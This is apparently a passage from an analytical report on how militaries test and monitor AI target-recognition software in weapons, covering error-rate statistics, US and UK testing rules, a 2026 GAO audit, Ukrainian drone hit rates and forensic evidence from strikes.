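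Comparable figures for soldiers are scarce. Armies investigate some wrongful strikes, but they seldom record how many civilian vehicles a crew saw and correctly left alone, which is needed to calculate an error rate. The published comparison of Army analysts with Maven gives no false-alarm rate for either, and the Army's laboratory tests with thermal images used only military vehicles, so neither shows how often a tired crew mistakes a farm lorry for a military truck and fires.

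An army could compare the error rates of soldiers and software by having both identify the same vehicles under the same conditions, with the same information and time. If soldiers wrongly reported 2% of non-targets as targets and the software 1%, testers would need about 1,800 independent encounters for the soldiers and as many for the software to have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. If the software's error rate were only 20% lower than the soldiers', each would need nearly 14,000. Testers must also compare the same kind of figure for both. If software makes no errors in 100 trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3%. That does not make it worse than a crew with a measured average of 2%, because the crew's figure is an estimate rather than an upper limit.

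Tests should compare the error rate of officers using the software with that of officers working without it, because a person authorises each strike in both cases. The comparison must also account for the number of strikes, since software that makes each strike more accurate could still leave civilians in the area worse off. If officers working without the software authorised 100 strikes and 5% were wrong, there would be five wrong strikes. If the software reduced the error rate to 2% but allowed 1,000 strikes, there would be 20.

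### The same mistake across a fleet

Software and soldiers can fail in different patterns even when their average error rates are the same. Suppose 100 crews each encounter a new model of ambulance, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a military truck. On average one crew will be wrong, and there is almost no chance that ten will be. Now suppose 100 drones run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the software mistakes this model for a military truck. The average is again one error, but either none of the drones is wrong or all 100 are.

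Weapons that use the same software will nearly all classify the same ambulance the same way. This makes a low average error rate less reassuring, and it means that testing 100 copies on that ambulance is close to running a single trial.

Soldiers, like machines, can all make the same mistake, but they are less likely to. They share training, orders and intelligence, so a false report that an enemy is using white cars could mislead many crews. But crews notice different things, and one may hear about another's error before repeating it. Copies of a program lack this variety unless the army deliberately uses several independently developed programs.

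One advantage of shared software is that an army can correct a fault everywhere at once. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, although the system still has it. The Army could make that change for every battery, which is much easier than correcting the habits of thousands of soldiers.

A software update is less straightforward, because it can introduce a new fault in every weapon as easily as it removes an old one. Salako and Muhammad cite Bayesian methods that carry evidence over from the previous version, so testers don't have to start over. These methods assume the update has improved the software, which an army that retrains its software overnight will have had little time to check.

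## Testing programmes and evidence from combat

The United States and Britain both require tests before their forces use AI in weapons, but neither appears to have published a maximum error rate for software that finds targets. Their rules mainly specify who runs the tests, who approves the results and what must happen when the system changes.

### What the official rules require

The testing requirements in Section 3 of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A weapon that needs an officer's approval for each target is exempt from the special senior review but must still be tested. The Department of Defense requires developmental tests, which check whether a system works as its engineers intended, and operational tests, which check whether troops can use it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.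 Testers must also look for unintended behaviour. For example, a recognition program could label a vehicle correctly and a tracker could then transfer that label to the wrong vehicle, even if both are good at their own tasks.

The test results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as expected, but the directive sets no figure for this. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it requires unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels". A single threshold would make little sense for weapons as different as a ship's missile interceptor and a drone that hunts trucks near a town. But without one, each programme chooses its own, so a commander who hears that a system passed its tests also needs to know what threshold it met.

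The department has issued more detailed guidance since late 2024. Its manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (US Department of Defense, 2024), which took effect that December, sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (US Department of Defense, 2025) covers the earlier stage of developmental testing, and a later guidebook (US Department of Defense, 2025) covers that stage for autonomous systems.

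Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They apply to the ministry's AI in general, so they cover decision-support software, which the US directive appears to leave out. JSP 936 requires AI to comply with national and international law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Testers can measure reliability fairly easily as an error rate, but it is much less clear what result would show that a targeting program was human-centred. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the requirements and examines the practical difficulties of carrying them out.

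Engineers test ordinary aircraft software by writing a detailed requirement for each small part of the program and then testing that part. This is difficult with a neural network, because no part of it was written by an engineer to recognise, say, a cargo bed. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of British military flying, warns that such differences may create risks that are hard to quantify, and that it cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to limit what the AI can do. A simple, separately tested program could block weapon release outside a marked area, whatever label the network produced.

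Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to review new weapons to determine whether their use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but conducts similar reviews under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires them for both new and modified weapons. States do not have to publish their reviews, and the Protocol does not specify how to conduct them.

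Lawyers reviewing a weapon cannot judge whether commanders could direct it at military objectives unless testers have measured how often it selects civilian vehicles as targets. A favourable review covers only the uses the lawyers considered, and the commander remains responsible for the legality of each attack.

### From the laboratory to approval

If an army wants to put its truck-recognition software on a drone, testers begin with the components. They count the software's errors on images that the developers kept out of training, then check the camera, the tracker and the radio link separately.

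A system can perform only moderately well even when each of its components is good. Suppose the camera covers 80% of the trucks in a district, the software reports 95% of the trucks on camera, the tracker successfully follows 90% of those, and the link delivers 90% of the resulting reports. If these figures are independent, the officer receives usable reports on only about 62% of the trucks. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, makes the related point that technical measures of a system or its modules may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

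Testers next use simulation, which lets them cut the radio link at the worst moment, or put a bus beside the truck one second before release, without endangering anyone. They can also feed simulated camera images to the drone's real computer. This may reveal that software that was fast enough in the laboratory overheats the smaller machine or runs too slowly on it.

In field trials, the drone flies over real vehicles on a test range. US Army software for recognising targets from drones is at about this stage. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the Army has tried the software with an operational unit, has adapted it in response to soldiers' comments and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Army trains the software on images from varied environments so that it can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions, but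 the article gives no error rates. Yuma is in a desert, so the Army would also need trials in other environments.

Range trials need to include civilian vehicles to produce a useful false-alarm rate, so the army would have to hire lorries and drive them among the targets. In the operational tests that follow, ordinary soldiers should use the system when they are tired and short of time, because the army needs to know the combined error rate of the officer and the software.

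For weapons that need the senior review, three officials must check the test results before fielding. They must also confirm that operators have had suitable training, that someone will monitor the system for changes, that engineers can correct unexpected behaviour quickly and that lawyers have completed their review. Most human-authorised weapons go through the ordinary purchasing process instead. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the tests in Section 3 or the separately required legal review.

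### Monitoring and retesting

A test result covers one version of the software in particular conditions. US rules therefore require programmes to watch for changes in the system, its data and its surroundings that call for more testing. Operators also need to know about any problem. The Washington Times reported that the new watch on the Gettysburg did not know the ship's friend-or-foe system was faulty.

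It can take a long time to notice that software has got worse. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 1 in 5,100, with 980 non-targets per mission, the software would average about four false reports in 20 missions, or about eight if the rate doubled. An alarm set to sound at eight false reports would go off about 4% of the time even if the rate had not changed, and would miss the doubling about half the time. These figures assume that somebody checks every report against ground truth.

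After a software update, testers have to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive emphasises operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and the transitions between them. Suppose an update lets a drone return from attacking to searching when the truck it is targeting disappears under a bridge. The recognition software may be unchanged, but the drone can now select a different vehicle as its target. A new transition between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

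Running the old and new versions on the same vehicles can reveal new errors that a comparison of totals would hide. If the old version wrongly reports 40 of 10,000 civilian vehicles and the new one 30, 22 of those 30 might be vehicles that the old version labelled correctly. Testers should find out what the 22 have in common, because officers won't expect the new errors. They may have learned to distrust reports on fuel tankers, for example, when the new version makes its mistakes on flatbed lorries.

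Under the directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs another senior review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or other features "substantially differ" from what officials approved. An update that raises the false-alarm rate by 5% may not seem substantial, but 20 such updates would multiply the rate by 2.7. Testers therefore have to compare each new version with the approved version as well as the previous one.

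The directive also requires tests to confirm that AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Rapid retraining is useful against an enemy who keeps changing camouflage, but an army that can retrain its software overnight and needs three weeks to test it will be tempted to skip the testing.

A system that keeps learning while in use is much harder to test. If the software adjusts itself after each mission, the version that began a 16-mission test will no longer exist when the test ends. If 100 drones each learn from their own experience, the army will soon have 100 different programs to test. The safest arrangement is to keep the software fixed in use, collect its data, retrain it centrally and test the new version before giving it to every drone. This sacrifices some adaptability, but the army knows it has tested the version its drones are using.

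### The 2026 audit

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examines ten projects, each from a different part of the department. Some are for automatic target recognition. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June to August 2025, and project details were updated to March 2026.

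| What officials reported | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| The department will continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 7 |
| They do not know whether it will | 3 |
| Their office has identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Their office has not identified any | 4 |
| None of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI principles | 4 |

The four offices that had identified no risks may be more worrying than the six that had, since any system for use in war very likely has some. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, quotes the review's director as saying that the principles came from a memo and were not binding rules. It also reports that some projects were at an early stage. Not all ten projects were weapons, so the three officials who were unsure about monitoring had not necessarily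 broken Directive 3000.09.

The sample is also too small to represent the department. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and told GAO that the real number was probably higher. The survey recorded what officials said about their projects, and the published results contain no error rates, so they do not show whether any of the ten systems picks the right targets.

The findings on staff matter for weapons because Directive 3000.09 makes the Pentagon's chief AI office responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. GAO reports that the office's Responsible AI Division had the task of building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 pieces of work in the department's plan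 were unfinished in April, and that the council coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

Some gaps affected testing directly. According to the account of the report in *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, the Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms in companies' proprietary models, and the Marine Corps complained that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If a company will not describe its training images, testers cannot tell whether their test images are new to the software.

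GAO recommended that the council get a formal charter and that the department address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both but, according to NPR, had done neither by 22 October. AI office officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising.

### Fewer testers and faster reviews

The Pentagon's independent test office has also shrunk. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require. The armed services still run most tests themselves, but Directive 3000.09 relies on this office to approve test plans for major programmes, judge whether tests were realistic and decide what data programmes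 must collect after fielding. With half the staff, it cannot examine as many systems as thoroughly.

Legal reviews are also getting faster. A September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems provides for reviews within ten days. That may be enough for a radio jammer whose effects the lawyers already know, or for a small change to an approved weapon, but it is much too short to gather new evidence. If nobody has tested an interceptor near civilian aircraft, the lawyers can only refuse approval, restrict its use or approve it without that test.

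Project Agincourt goes further, with a plan to judge systems by competitions and combat. Competitions compare products quickly and under the same conditions, but what they measure depends on the scoring. If the judges count only tanks, a drone that hits nine of ten tanks and also a lorry beats one that hits eight tanks and nothing else. A competition also produces a winner even when no entrant is good enough to use.

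Combat exposes a system to real jamming, weather and deception, which no test range reproduces fully. But if a weapon fails while it is being tested in combat, people can die. Under Directive 3000.09, making a weapon available for operational use counts as fielding, even if it is a prototype. An autonomous weapon that needs the senior review would therefore have to pass it, or get a waiver, before its first mission.

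Some members of Congress think the Pentagon is moving too fast. According to Military Times, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote on 21 September 2026 that recent events had raised concern about agencies putting rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of "effective governance". Coons and Reed have also proposed a bill, but it does not appear to have become law.

### The case for speed

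Hegseth argues that the dangers of moving too slowly in military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The argument is a serious one, because drone crews and the people who jam them can change their methods within weeks, so software may no longer work by the time it passes a year-long test. If new software makes fewer mistakes than a tired crew, both soldiers and civilians may also die before it is approved.

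Testing could often be faster. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO used an earlier review to compare the Pentagon's methods with those of leading companies. It concluded that weapons would reach the troops faster if testers joined a project at the start, tested repeatedly as it developed and got regular comments from users. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. CNAS suggests changing test safety rules that suit crewed vehicles when testing uncrewed ones, since a crash is less dangerous with nobody on board.

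Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. This is true of a false report that wastes a missile on an empty lorry, but less so of a missed sign of surrender, which may do the attacker no military harm. An army that tests only what helps it win could therefore leave missed surrenders out of its tests.

The case for quick approval is much stronger for changes such as a new radio frequency or a better way to navigate without satellites. These can make a drone more likely to arrive, and the army will soon find out if they don't work. A change to the software that chooses targets can do harm that nobody notices for months. An army could approve the first kind of change quickly and require a full comparison with the approved version for the second, but it would also have to check that supposedly minor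 updates had not altered target selection. The argument that delay leads to deaths also depends on testing, because nobody can say that new software is safer than a crew until someone has measured both.

### What hit rates in Ukraine measure

The best-known figures for AI-guided drones come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar. She reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a crew might need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

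The reported improvement is plausible. In a common arrangement, the pilot selects a vehicle on the video and the software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where hills or jamming often cut the radio link. The size of the improvement is much less certain because the figures do not come from a controlled trial. The best crews may have received the new equipment first, or crews may have used it against easier targets.

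Estimates of the baseline success rate also vary. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) estimates that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones fail to reach their targets, so 20% to 40% reach them. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit there, reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The figure falls to between 20% and 30% if he includes missions called off before launch, for example because of weather or jamming. An AI system could therefore appear to double a unit's success rate simply because cancelled missions were counted before its introduction but not after.

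Even a perfectly measured hit rate measures only how often drones strike the object that a person or machine chose. In an invented example, guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, but 80% of the chosen vehicles are military trucks in both cases.

| | Drones launched | Military trucks hit | Other vehicles hit | Drones that miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 100 | 12 | 3 | 85 |
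| With guidance | 100 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Without guidance, same number of trucks hit | 500 | 60 | 15 | 425 |

Guidance makes each drone five times as effective, but one hit in five is still on the wrong vehicle. If the army launches as many drones as before, it will hit five times as many wrong vehicles. If it launches only enough to destroy the same number of trucks, it will hit the same number of wrong vehicles as before, and far fewer stray drones will come down elsewhere. People living nearby could be safer or in more danger, depending on how many drones the army launches.

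A drone with a higher hit rate is more likely to kill a civilian if its pilot deliberately targets one. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had murdered civilians in Kherson province with short-range drones, whose operators could see the victims on live video.

### Attacks without a person in the loop

A report in June 2026 described drones attacking without a human in the loop. That phrase can describe very different events. The pilot may have selected a vehicle before the link failed, so the software only had to steer. A commander may have approved attacks on any armoured vehicle in an area and left the software to pick one. Or the software may have chosen from everything its camera recorded, with no limits on type or place. The explosion can look the same in all three cases, but only the last two are evidence of whether the software can choose a target.

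An earlier case from Libya shows how little a brief account can establish. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that retreating forces had been attacked by remotely piloted drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. The panel did not specify which, and it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or had been in autonomous mode. Many news reports nevertheless presented this as the first time a machine had chosen to kill someone. The head of the Kargu-2's manufacturer later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

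Physical evidence can help establish whether a drone selects its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that wreckage from a Russian drone called the V2U contained a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia processor, and said that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. This is plausible because the processor is powerful enough to run recognition software. But the same processor could also be used to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, or to follow a vehicle that a pilot had selected.

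A strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 also provided forensic evidence. The value of such evidence depends on which parts of the weapon survive.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful processor and camera | The drone could have run recognition software | What software it ran |
| No working radio receiver | Nobody steered it at the end | Whether someone chose the target before launch |
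| Recognition program in the memory | Which kinds of object it could label | Whether it used the program in this attack |
| Flight log or onboard video | What it labelled and when it committed to the attack | What the crew had approved |
| Crew's orders or messages | Which target or category they approved | Whether the drone followed those limits |

To show that software chose a target, investigators would usually need the drone's log and proof of what the crew had approved. They would also need to know what the object was to show that the choice was wrong. A burnt-out bus is strong evidence that the drone hit a civilian vehicle, but it doesn't show whether the drone labelled the bus as a lorry, aimed at an armoured vehicle beside it or went off course. These causes need different remedies, and only a mistaken label is a fault in the recognition software.

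### Why combat records rarely give error rates

Many attack drones destroy themselves along with their cameras, and jamming often ends the video before the impact. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. It receives video of 40 hits and 20 misses, and loses contact with the other 40 drones. Counting only complete videos gives a hit rate of 67%. The true rate could be from 40%, if all the lost drones missed, to 80%, if they all hit. The lost drones probably did worse than the rest, since whatever cut the video may also have stopped the attack, but how much worse is uncertain.

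Published videos are even less representative, because armies and manufacturers release the ones that make them look good. Official archives can have a similar bias. Ukraine awards drone units points for hits confirmed on video, and the units can exchange these points for equipment, so they have much more reason to submit their successes than to record their mistakes carefully.

A clear video of a hit may show little about whether the target was chosen correctly. It might show a green lorry exploding, but not who owned it. If the unit records the lorry as military because the software classified it that way, the record will always agree with the software. Crews also seldom record the vehicles they left alone, so even an accurate list of strikes gives at most the precision of approved strikes, meaning the share that hit valid targets. That figure combines the software's errors with the officers'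 corrections.

Civilian deaths are especially likely to go unrecorded, because the attacker often cannot visit the site afterwards. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq by the US-led coalition against Islamic State. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The coalition had used human crews, precise weapons and extensive video. An army that relied on its own footage to judge recognition software could easily be wrong by as much.

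In combat, it is much easier to find faults than to show that serious mistakes are rare. If drones keep losing their targets in fog, crews will notice within days, and a single confirmed attack on an ambulance proves that such an attack can happen. But an absence of reported mistakes may mean only that nobody looked for them.

An army could get a usable estimate of its error rate by deciding in advance which strikes to investigate. If it picked 100 at random from 2,000 and independent investigators found that eight had hit the wrong object, the error rate for all 2,000 would probably be between about 4% and 15%. The investigators would need the original video, the software's labels, the officer's decision and some way to learn what had been at the site. They would also have to report how many of the 100 strikes they could not resolve. If 30 remained unresolved, the sample could contain anywhere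 from eight to 38 wrong strikes.
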